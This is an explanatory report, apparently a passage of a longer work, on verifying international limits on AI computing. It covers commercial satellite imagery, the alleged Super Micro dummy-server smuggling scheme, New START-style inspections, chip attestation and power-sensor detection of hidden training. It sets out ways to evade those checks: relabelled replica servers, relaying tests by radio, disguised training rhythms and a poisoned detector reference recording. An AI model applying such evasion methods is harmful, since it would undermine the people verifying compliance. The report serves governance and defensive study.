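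Small states and independent researchers often have no satellite of their own. They can buy images directly from a commercial operator, which gives them a fairly good chain of custody, but the operator can stop selling. In March 2026 Planet delayed its Middle East images by 14 days. Reuters' *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images* (2026) reports that on 4 April Planet announced it would indefinitely withhold images dating back to 9 March, because the US government had asked all providers to do so. The government feared that Iran was using commercial images to choose targets. Vantor had already imposed restrictions, which it attributed to its own policies.

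SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported in July that Planet was restoring the images. In late November, Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) said access was still only partly restored. The restrictions had also covered Gaza and southern Lebanon. Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors had quickly offered images of the same places. Abdel-Ghani's *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (2026) included monitoring of Iran's nuclear programme among the work at risk.

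Owning satellites reduces this dependence but does not end it. The United Arab Emirates has five radar satellites that can show details 25 centimetres across, and it decides for itself where to point them. But it built them with a Finnish company. *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026) notes that Finland is subject to EU export controls, which had already delayed images of the Gulf of Oman after a diplomatic approach from Washington.

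### Calling a genuine image false

Once people know that convincing fakes exist, anyone confronted with genuine evidence can dismiss it as fake. Researchers named this advantage the "liar's dividend" in 2018. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes several cases. In one, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves after US strikes hit a school in Minab, in southern Iran. Some opposition accounts run by Iranians abroad called the photograph AI-generated, but later checks confirmed it was genuine.

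In May 2025, social media users claimed that a video of Palestinians cheering at an American- and Israeli-backed aid site in Rafah was AI-generated. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist, found no sign of AI. Alimardani and Rigot regard the video as real footage that its makers used for propaganda.

People can also discredit a genuine picture by altering it. In April 2024, unknown people used AI to add a third leg to an injured man in a photograph from a Gaza hospital, and the altered photograph then circulated as supposed proof that images of Palestinian victims were AI-generated. An inspected party could similarly add an obvious AI error to a copy of a verifier's satellite image, release the copy, and point out the error. The verifier could respond with the original image if it had given someone else a hash of it beforehand.

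People sometimes discredit their own cause by sharing AI-generated images. In April 2026 a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated picture of bloodstained streets in Tehran as evidence of massacres of protesters that January. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this helped the Iranian government dismiss genuine evidence of the killings. Iran's embassy in Austria made a similar mistake when it illustrated the Minab strike with an AI-generated picture of a child's bloody backpack, PolitiFact reported.

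Automated checks can add to the confusion. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that for hours Grok, the chatbot built into X, misidentified a genuine photograph of the Minab school as an old picture from elsewhere.

The Carnegie cases involve photographs and videos, not satellite images, and most of the accusers were online accounts. It is less clear how well the tactic would work for a government facing other governments. When the Washington Post published its count of the damage, the US military did not call the images false. A spokesperson disputed that the damage was extensive and said such assessments could mislead. A state accused of hiding a data centre might also find it easier to admit that the picture is genuine and claim the building is a cold-storage warehouse.

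### Making a genuine image harder to deny

A claim of forgery is hard to sustain if several governments' satellites recorded the same thing. The Washington Post could check Iran's images because the EU runs Copernicus and makes its images public. Images from two American companies would have been less useful because of the risk of a common-cause failure: one request from the US government could make both unavailable.

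Operators could also have their satellites sign each image before sending it to the ground. The camera industry has already tried signing at capture with C2PA, a standard that attaches a signed history to a picture. Nikon added it to its Z6 III camera in a software update on 27 August 2025. Within days, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*, a user named Adam Horshack showed that the camera's multiple-exposure function, which combines several pictures into one, could be used to get around the authenticity check.

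Nikon confirmed a fault on 4 September and suspended the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). It then decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reported. A certificate is the company's statement that a signing key is genuine, so revoking them all also removed this evidence for authentic photographs. Canon (2026) has since launched a C2PA system with trusted timestamps for two cameras. Timestamps help if a key leaks on a known date, because earlier signatures remain credible, but they are less useful if the camera's software was faulty from the start.

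Horshack could get the camera to sign a misleading picture without stealing a key. A satellite is harder to tamper with than a camera in someone's hands, but its operator might sign years of images before anyone found a similar fault. The signature would also prove little to a state that suspected the operator or its government of fabricating the image.

Sharing raw data with a neutral body would partly address that suspicion. Raw data include every band of light the sensor recorded, the time, and the satellite's position, so outside experts could reprocess the image and check, for example, whether the shadows fit the position of the sun. A capable forger could simulate all of this, so the operator should deposit the data immediately, before anyone knows which images will matter. If military secrecy requires a delay, such as Planet's 14 days, the operator could deposit only a hash at first.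 Copernicus's public archive already provides some of this protection, because anyone can download the data early and keep a copy.

### What a satellite can see of a data centre

Large data centres are well suited to satellite monitoring because they take months to build and do not move. The research group Epoch AI uses free Sentinel-2 images to see when builders clear the land and finish the roofs. Scher and Thiergart add that satellites can detect the construction of power infrastructure and that infrared images may reveal a working data centre by its steady temperature through the day.

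The cooling equipment is the best evidence of the site's size. A rack of 72 recent AI chips uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a typical rack in other data centres, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Almost all of that power becomes heat. Epoch AI counts the cooling units and their fans, and combines the count with permits and hardware specifications to estimate how much power the chips can use. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the published method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images, which could be a problem if an accused state disputed the result.

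Counting fans requires much sharper images than Sentinel-2 provides, and these come largely from commercial operators. If a government restricted such images of its own territory, outsiders might be able to see that a hall existed but not estimate its capacity.

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* shows the limits of the method. It estimates that the site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of computing power and the equivalent of 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but marks the likely user as "speculative". If each H100-equivalent sustained the speed assumed earlier, the site could finish a 10²⁵ FLOP training run in about 35 hours. The images do not show whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

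Generative AI does little to help a state hide a large data centre. If the state calls one image fake, anyone with a satellite can take another the following week. The state can more plausibly dispute what the building is for, because satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, according to Scher and Thiergart. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends combining images with inspections of suspect sites.

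Small sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that 1,000 H100-equivalents draw about 1 megawatt, roughly as much as a large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse. Ten such sites, if they could work together without losing speed, would match the 10,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples, which needs only a month to complete a forbidden run.

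## Dummy servers shown to inspectors of AI hardware

Satellite images may show that a building has enough cooling for 10,000 AI chips, but an inspector has to go inside to check whether the chips are there. American prosecutors say that in 2025 a group of smugglers prepared for such visits by filling a warehouse with thousands of fake AI servers.

### The charges and the guilty plea

The United States requires a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designs these chips, and Super Micro, a Californian company, builds servers around them. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to evade the rule: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member of Super Micro; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker.

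*Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the US Department of Justice, summarizes the indictment's main claims. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, using papers that presented it as the final user. A shipping firm then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

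As the orders grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the charges. Prosecutors allege that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it seem that the buyer had enough data-centre space for all the servers it had bought. For an audit in August 2025, the group allegedly put thousands of non-working replicas where the real servers should have been. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* adds that, during a separate inspection, a company auditor who should have been on site was allegedly elsewhere, enjoying himself at the buyer's expense.

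The US Department of Commerce, which enforces the export rules, carried out its own inspection in December 2025. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker prepared some of the same replicas for it. The two unpacked the replicas, used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, and then repacked everything in Super Micro's packaging. Surveillance cameras recorded them doing this. The press release calls it an attempt to pass the inspection but does not state whether the Commerce officer was deceived.

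Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). That article takes its details of the replicas from the indictment, so the plea alone does not show that Sun admitted the detail about the hair dryer. Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026) reports that Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court. Super Micro is not a defendant and describes itself as a victim. Prosecutors say the camera footage shows Sun and the other broker, so it is weaker evidence about what Liaw knew.

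### Why a sticker was enough

None of this required generative AI. The leases were ordinary false documents, and the replicas were physical objects that an honest inspector could see and count. The press release does not describe what the visitors did on site, but non-working copies fool only people who do not switch them on. The checks therefore almost certainly failed because they relied on labels and outward appearance. A cheap household tool was enough to defeat them, as it was for many of the seals tested at Los Alamos.

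Comparing serial numbers more carefully would not have helped much. The real servers had left the factory with genuine serial numbers, so a sticker with one of those numbers on a dummy server would match Super Micro's sales records.

Today's AI models could have saved the group some work on the leases and e-mails. They would have saved much more if the verifier had accepted photographs or a video call instead of a visit, because the group would not have needed to build the replicas. If the group had used a generated photograph of a full warehouse, investigators would also have had no camera footage of people changing labels.

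The auditors could also have checked records that the group didn't control. A landlord could have exposed a false lease. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.5 billion buys about 80,000 chips, which would draw roughly 80 megawatts if they were all running, and a power company would have known whether it was supplying a customer of that size.

In an earlier review of paperwork in 2024, a new Super Micro director examined 11 export transactions that the company's former auditor had noted and found no evidence that anyone had tried to evade the controls (Gerut 2026, *Supermicro’s co-founder allegedly smuggled $2.5 billion in Nvidia-chipped servers to China*). Prosecutors say the scheme began around October 2023, before this review. But the 11 transactions may not have included any sales to the Southeast Asian company, so it is hard to say whether false documents fooled the director or the director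 never saw the relevant sales.

Nvidia has since tightened its own checks on servers, according to *Supermicro smuggling probes reportedly push Nvidia to tighten AI server checks further* (Chen, 2026).

### How inspectors checked missiles under New START

New START, the American-Russian treaty of 2010, allowed each side 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Each had a unique identifying number that appeared in the data the two governments exchanged and that inspectors could read on site. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors gave 32 hours' notice but named the base only after landing, and the host then had to stop moving missiles in or out of it. At a missile base, the host stated how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors picked one missile, and the host had to open it so that they could count the covered warheads.

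The missile identifiers served a different purpose from the stickers in the warehouse. A country cheating on a missile limit wants to own more missiles than it has declared, and a missile whose number was missing from the exchanged data would have exposed the cheating. The country had little to gain from displaying a fake missile, since it would have counted towards the limit. The buyer in the Super Micro case, however, had to display servers it no longer had.

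An agreement on AI chips would give states a reason to hide chips that exceed a cap, or to leave replicas in a monitored hall and move the real chips elsewhere. Identifiers help inspectors notice extra chips, but inspectors need to test the hardware to notice replicas.

Short notice would have made the warehouse harder to prepare, but perhaps not hard enough to prevent the deception, since the group already owned the replicas. Two people who each take ten minutes to relabel a server can finish 384 in 32 hours of continuous work. Naming the site late would be a bigger obstacle, because a cheater would need replicas ready at every site the inspectors might choose.

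Missile inspectors also had time to work slowly. Suppose that 5% of missiles carried extra warheads and inspectors opened ten missiles a year, roughly the most the rules allowed. They would have a 40% chance of finding a violation in the first year and a more than 99% chance over ten years. Inspections at that pace would be of little use against a forbidden training run, which may be over in a month.

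The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. After the six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that the two sides were not talking. It said Washington had not accepted Moscow's offer to keep the main limits, preferring a "better" agreement that included China.

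On 19 November the presidents of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reported that their statement laid out no steps towards limits on weapons, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) noted that it set no timetable. Negotiators who wanted to inspect AI hardware could copy the New START procedures, but they would have no such inspections to observe.

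### Switching the servers on

A better check of AI hardware would keep the short notice and the inspectors' free choice, and add a test that a replica can't pass. The verifier would get its list of serial numbers from the manufacturer, not from the inspected party. Inspectors would draw servers at random from the list only after they had arrived and nothing could enter or leave the site. They would immediately put a seal on each chosen server so that nobody could swap it on the way to the test.

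The inspectors would then power it on. A server with eight chips draws roughly 8 kilowatts, about as much as three or four electric kettles, so even a warehouse could run a few at a time with some extra wiring and cooling.

Next, the inspectors would give the server a random number that nobody at the site had seen. Each chip would have to expand it into huge tables of whole numbers, multiply the tables together repeatedly, and return a hash of the result. At the speed assumed in earlier examples, 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a chip performs 2.4 × 10¹⁶ operations in a minute. An ordinary processor hidden inside a replica might manage 10¹² a second, and would need almost seven hours for the same work. An older AI chip that was a third as fast would need only three minutes, so the time limit has to be fairly tight.

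The inspectors wouldn't have to bring an AI chip. Calculations in whole numbers give exactly the same results on every working chip, so the verifier could run them beforehand on a chip it trusted and send the inspectors with a secret list of random inputs and their correct answers.

The inspected party's best way to cheat is probably to relay the test to a real server elsewhere. A replica with a hidden radio could send the random number to a server abroad and return its answer, and nobody would notice the delay in a calculation that takes a minute. Inspectors should therefore unplug every cable except the power supply and their own, and test the server in an enclosure that blocks radio signals. They should also measure how much electricity it uses, since a replica that only relays messages would draw very little. A bribed inspector could still leak the random numbers the day before, but splitting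 the list among several inspectors would make that harder.

The sampling formula from earlier gives the chance that 60 such checks find at least one dummy.

| Share of servers that are dummies | Each check always recognises a dummy | Each check recognises a dummy half the time | Inspectors read only labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 45% | 26% | 0% |
| 5% | 95% | 78% | 0% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 0% |

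The last column assumes that every label is correct, in which case the inspectors could read the label on every server in the building and find nothing wrong. If the real servers had already gone to China, as prosecutors allege, switching on two or three of the boxes would probably have exposed the dummies.

Inspectors can finish 60 tests in four and a half hours if each test takes 45 minutes and they run ten at once. Whether 60 is enough depends on how much computing the missing chips could do. At a site with 100,000 chips, a 5% shortfall is 5,000 chips, which would need about 58 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A 1% shortfall is 1,000 chips, which would need about 290 days. If the cap were ten times lower, at 10²⁴ FLOP, those 1,000 chips could reach it in about 29 days. To be 95% sure of catching a 1% shortfall, the inspectors would have to run about 300 tests.

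The test shows that a fast chip is present, but it doesn't identify the individual chip. An operator with two sites could move the same real servers between them from one inspection to the next. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting both sites on the same day or leaving seals on the servers they had tested. Other weaknesses would probably appear only when someone was paid to beat the test, as happened with seals.

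### A draft treaty with a switch-off rule

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a treaty led by the United States and China. It would halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than humans at every mental task, because they think such AI could cause human extinction. They want inspectors to do much more than count chips.

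The draft agreement prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It also prohibits anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed used above, they would take 18 days to reach the lower threshold and almost five years to reach the upper one. At the same price per chip, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 would contain about 16,000 chips, which together could reach the upper threshold in under two days.

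Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips, at least at first. If they could not verify what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch those chips off.

Earlier, an operator who destroyed nine days of logs benefited from the inspectors' uncertainty. Under the draft's switch-off rule, that operator would lose the use of the chips until the inspectors were satisfied. The rule is also unusually easy to check, because a hall of 100,000 chips draws about 100 megawatts when it is working and very little when it is off. Inspectors can measure that difference with an electricity meter they control, even if the logs are forged.

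Requiring owners to switch off their chips makes dummies more attractive, because a dummy looks just like a chip that is switched off. An owner could leave dummies in the racks of a hall that has been shut down and run the real chips somewhere else. Inspectors would have to test a random sample of chips before the shutdown, seal the racks, and occasionally break some of the seals to test again.

If 100,000 chips cost $3.1 billion and last four years, shutting them down wastes about $2 million a day and cuts off the customers who rely on them. A government might also claim to be unsatisfied with the evidence just to hurt a competitor. The draft puts the agreement under an executive council whose initial members are the United States and China, and either might have that motive. A neutral technical body with published criteria and a deadline for its decisions would reduce the risk, though a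 state that really did distrust the evidence might not accept being overruled.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge many of the drawbacks of their proposed treaty. It would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and America's lead, impose losses on industry, and risk leaking secrets through verification. It would also create some openings for authoritarian governments, though the researchers think the present course would create more. They do not think the political will for the treaty exists yet.

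Counting chips may also become less effective over time. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a 16-chip limit would have to fall below one chip within three years to give the same protection. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. This measure is much more intrusive, and inspectors would enforce it largely through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

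### Cost, intrusion and hidden sites

Testing 60 servers for an hour each would use about 0.02% of one day's capacity at a site with 12,500 servers. Staffing is a larger burden, since keeping one post filled around the clock takes about five inspectors. Two posts at each of 100 sites would need roughly 1,000 people, all with enough technical skill to notice a rigged test.

Owners would worry about what inspectors could learn. An owner would want to wipe a chosen server's memory before the test and read the inspectors' program in advance. The program can be short and needs to output only a hash. It is harder to stop inspectors from noticing how the owner has arranged the network and cooling. Covering some of the equipment would help, but the owner could also use the covers to hide things.

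A successful test, like an intact seal, doesn't show what the chips have been computing. Inspectors also can't test chips at a site they don't know about. Even a perfect check of the Southeast Asian warehouse would have revealed only that the servers were missing, not where in China they had gone. Scher and Thiergart recognised that their plan to track chips from the factory depends on preventing smuggling, and smuggling cases are common. Constantin noted that, the week before Sun's plea, prosecutors charged a Californian man with sending $300 million worth of AI servers to China.

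Chips that buyers already own are harder to track than new ones, which come from only a few factories. Scher and colleagues would look for them through mandatory reporting, sales records, electricity data, intelligence, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. They reject a voluntary register because some owners would refuse to join and each government would assume that the other was hiding chips. An owner could also hand over replicas for registration and keep the originals, so inspectors would need to test chips when they entered the register as well as afterwards.

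A verifier who found dummies at a declared site could estimate how many real servers to look for elsewhere. If 6 of 60 randomly chosen servers at a site of 12,500 were fake, the best estimate would be 1,250 missing servers, with a 95% confidence range of roughly 500 to 2,500, or 4,000 to 20,000 chips at eight per server.

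## Self-reporting chips and independent sensors: the six-layer proposal

Inspectors can confirm that a server contains a fast chip by switching it on, but they can't tell what the chip does after they leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a July 2025 paper by Mauricio Baker of the research organisation RAND and four co-authors, proposes six ways to find out, which it calls "layers". It describes each layer as a full set of checks that could verify compliance on its own, so the others would remain if one failed. The proposal covers only jobs that occupy thousands of AI chips for months.

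Each layer has to check four things: whether the declared jobs ran as described, whether the models, data and code in them complied with the rules, whether the declared data centres also ran large undeclared jobs, and whether there are undeclared data centres. A cheat needs to get past only one of these checks, so a layer is about as strong as its weakest check.

| Layer | What it observes | What this evidence covers | What has to fill the gaps |
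|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Software, models and data inside the chip | Declared jobs, their contents, and undeclared jobs on declared chips | Chips that refuse forbidden work, in case of hidden sites |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Declared and undeclared jobs at declared sites | Tests of models on separate computers; tracking chips from the factory |
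| Analog sensors | Power, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Undeclared jobs at declared sites | Re-execution of declared jobs; tests on separate computers; tracking chips or locking servers |
| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | All four questions | Nothing, if the right people know and speak |
| Interviews | What employees give away when questioned | All four questions | Nothing, if they lie badly |
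| National intelligence | Informers, intercepted messages, computer networks | All four questions | Nothing, if the agencies are good enough |

The three layers that rely on people could start soonest. Published credits list 287 contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, so a secret project of that size would involve many people who could leak it. But a state could give the forbidden work to a small, closely watched team, and as AI does more of the engineering, fewer people will need to know. Baker and colleagues expected that cheaters could get around the three technical layers until research had made substantial progress.

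### Chip attestation, step by step

An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about itself. It combines the signatures, hashes and challenges described earlier. A typical check has five steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer fixes a secret key in the chip and records the matching public key.
2. Each time the chip starts, it computes hashes of the software it loads. Together these hashes are the *measurement*.
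3. The verifier sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
4. The chip signs the number and the measurement together with its secret key and returns them.
5. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, then compares the measurement with the one that approved software should produce.

The fresh number rules out an old reply, and generative AI doesn't help to forge a new one without the key.

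A valid reply shows which software the chip loaded, but not what jobs it ran. Baker and colleagues would therefore have the approved software sign a certificate for every job, recording which code and data produced which model. An operator might delete a certificate, so the chip would also keep a count of certificates signed, which can only go up. If the count is 412 and the operator hands over 411 certificates, one is missing. The operator might also load different software between two checks. To catch this, the chip could have a second counter that goes up whenever the chip runs without approved software.

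The hard part is writing software that recognises what a job is doing. An operator could disguise a model's weights as some other kind of data, and nobody has a complete method for detecting this. Scale is another problem, because a large training run uses thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100 has its keys fused in at the factory and can already produce attestations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported in April 2026 that Nvidia's secure mode did not yet work across several chips at once.

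Secure chips can also run a verifier's tests on a model without revealing the model to the verifier. Britain's AI Security Institute tried this in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

### Checking where a chip is

The timed location checks described earlier can use the same signed reply. Suppose smugglers have taken a chip to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, its location in the export papers. A server in Singapore requires a reply within 5 milliseconds, but light takes about 17 milliseconds to travel to Shenzhen and back, so the chip cannot reply in time. A chip in Singapore should meet the limit easily, even though signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light.

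*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that several dozen such servers could cover the world for less than $1 million over several years. A response within 5 milliseconds shows only that the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server, so the method cannot distinguish a declared hall from an undeclared one across the road. Some data centres also keep their chips off the internet for security, and those chips would not respond.

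The United States may soon require something similar for exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make exporters track chips through inspections, written assurances from companies, or location signals from the chips. Written assurances would be the easiest to fake, as the false leases in the Super Micro case suggest. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet the requirements. Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to a request for comment.

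In November, senators were considering the Chip Security Act and two other chip-security bills for the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported that on 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills. The main one would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It is not clear whether the Chip Security Act is among the three, and the defence bill had not yet passed. The Act would have one country track its own exports, whereas a treaty would need both sides to accept the results.

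### Whom the verifier has to trust

Attestation requires the verifier to trust the companies behind the chip instead of the operator. The designer could build in a hidden function, and it can normally also approve new software for the chip. The factory could keep copies of the secret keys or alter the circuit. Whoever maintains the list of genuine public keys could add one for a chip that doesn't exist. In an international agreement, the state that the verifier is checking may also control the designer.

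Researchers with physical access have broken the security features of commercial chips from several leading companies. Chipmakers can fix some flaws with software updates, but usually not flaws in the circuit itself. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could revoke the designer's authority to approve software and jointly work out what measurement legitimate software should give. The two sides could also take apart a random sample of chips, which may have up to 100 layers, and compare them with the published design. This would force chip companies to reveal a lot about their products. It would also have to work for chips whose makers chose speed over security, as customers usually prefer.

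Rival governments have reasons to refuse even a sound design. A Chinese data centre full of American chips would have to prove its compliance using keys that an American company had installed, and China might fear that the chips were also sending other information to the United States. If China used Huawei chips instead, the United States might suspect that they would attest to anything. Some proposals would go further by making chips slow down or stop unless an outside authority kept renewing their licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects countries that import chips to resist this, since a few chip-producing states would control the mechanism, and notes that the IAEA cannot turn off a nuclear plant remotely. Several governments could share the authority, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

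The same taxonomy rates 20 hardware methods on a four-step scale from deployable to speculative. Of its six methods for verification, only physical inspection is ready. Ordinary commercial attestation and software location checks need engineering but no new science, while attestation that could withstand a state with physical possession of the chips still needs research. The taxonomy cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, then four more years to spread widely. If work began in January 2027, they would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. By then, chipmaking may have spread to more countries, which would make it harder to require the feature on every chip.

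### Enclosures that react to tampering

Because the chips themselves are hard to secure, some designs seal the AI chip in an enclosure with a small processor that monitors everything passing in or out. If somebody opens the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secret keys and may also blow tiny fuses to disable the chip permanently. This applies Johnston's anti-evidence idea, with the chip's attestation key as the secret.

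A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat one enclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that defeating thousands would be implausibly expensive, so enclosures need only leave evidence of an attack. If each of a site's 100,000 chips had its own enclosure and a state had tampered with 10,000 of them, inspectors checking 50 at random would have a 99.5% chance of finding at least one, provided they recognised the damage. A hidden function that a designer or factory puts into every guard processor is a more serious danger, because inspectors would have no unaltered processor for comparison.

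Enclosures that disable chips also make accidents expensive. If one server in 1,000 triggered its enclosure by mistake each year, a site with 12,500 servers would lose about 100 chips a year, worth roughly $3 million. Repairs would be as awkward as with seals, and someone the verifier trusts would also have to install new keys after each repair.

### What a power trace reveals

A sensor that the verifier owns avoids most of these problems because it doesn't ask the chip anything. It measures the electricity going in.

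Training repeats the same cycle about once a second, often for weeks. In each cycle, the chips run a batch of data through the model, work backwards to see how each weight contributed to the errors, and update the weights. In a large run they also have to exchange results, and their power draw drops while they wait. Chips answering customers' requests draw power less regularly, because the requests arrive at random and differ in length.

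The taxonomy's April survey noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring would misclassify other work as training. Several have since done so.

The cheapest source is telemetry, the readings such as power and temperature that chips already report to software. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected these readings from 93 training jobs, 59 of them disguised, as well as 40 inference jobs and 19 jobs unrelated to machine learning. Their classifier was about 98% accurate overall but caught the hardest disguise only 43% of the time. A bigger weakness, which even a perfect classifier would not fix, is that the operator controls the software that passes on the readings, and so can invent them or replay old ones from a permitted job.

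In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped their own probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They recorded five-second samples of 17 AI models and 25 other workloads, including an idle chip. A classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the weight update, which depends on the speed of the chip's memory and causes a short dip in power.

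They then tried four ways of hiding the training. For each one, they tested a classifier trained on only the other three disguises. It detected at least 99% of samples for three of the four. The exception mixed small updates to part of the model into ordinary inference, and the classifier detected it between 48% and 88% of the time. An extra rule for detecting the dip raised this to at least 98%. The disguises also slowed training by 28% to 69%.

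Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead trained a detector only on the declared work and had it flag anything that looked different, so the verifier didn't have to anticipate disguises. It flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained hidden training. When training came in short bursts between ordinary requests, it caught all 188 bursts, typically within three seconds.

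The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a reliable rate, but if that rate held, a site with 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. A verifier would have to ignore single alarms and look for thousands of chips that trigger alarms at the same time, as they would in a large training run.

A meter on the supply to the whole building would need far less equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that takes at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of eight disguises, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73% of five-minute samples, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of these runs. In small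 experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result. If that held for the run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-chip cluster would need 56 to 106 days to complete it instead of 29.

These are good results for such a simple instrument, but they come from a model of a data centre. The simulation mostly assumed that the rhythm reaches the meter unchanged, but batteries or other equipment in between could flatten it. The evidence also comes from a small group of connected researchers. Baker and Kulp both co-wrote the six-layer proposal, and Baker also co-wrote the building study and Kulp the H200 one. Kimpson's H200 came from the same hosting company. None of this makes the figures wrong, but somebody with an interest in defeating the sensors should try to do so next. Kimpson did not test an operator who adjusts the disguise after studying the detector.

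### A true reading of a staged load

A sealed, signed and accurate meter still reports whatever load the operator chooses to put on it, so an operator can stage the readings. Kimpson's experiments include a clear example. The detector needs a reference recording of declared work, which the verifier makes on the operator's chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, or about 90 seconds of training in half an hour of recording. Afterwards the detector missed every sample of one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms. Testing it on undisguised training would not have revealed the problem, because it still flagged more than 99% of those samples.

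The probe worked properly throughout. To prevent this kind of cheating, the verifier has to either control what the chips do during the reference recording, or make the recording on its own hardware and hope that the two sets of chips behave alike.

The building meter has a similar weakness because it detects a regular cycle, which work other than training can also have. An operator could declare a scientific simulation with a cycle like training's and run it until the verifier got used to the alarms. Generative AI could help design such a decoy, but the chips would still have to run it, and they couldn't train a model while doing so.

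Power use is a poor guide to the amount of computing. Suppose, with invented figures, that an honest operator could use anywhere from 60 to 100 units of energy for a declared job. A cheater could do the job with 60 units and use the other 40 for hidden work. If each hidden operation uses half as much energy as a declared one, the hidden work contains a third more operations than the declared work, and the metered total is still within the range for an honest operator.

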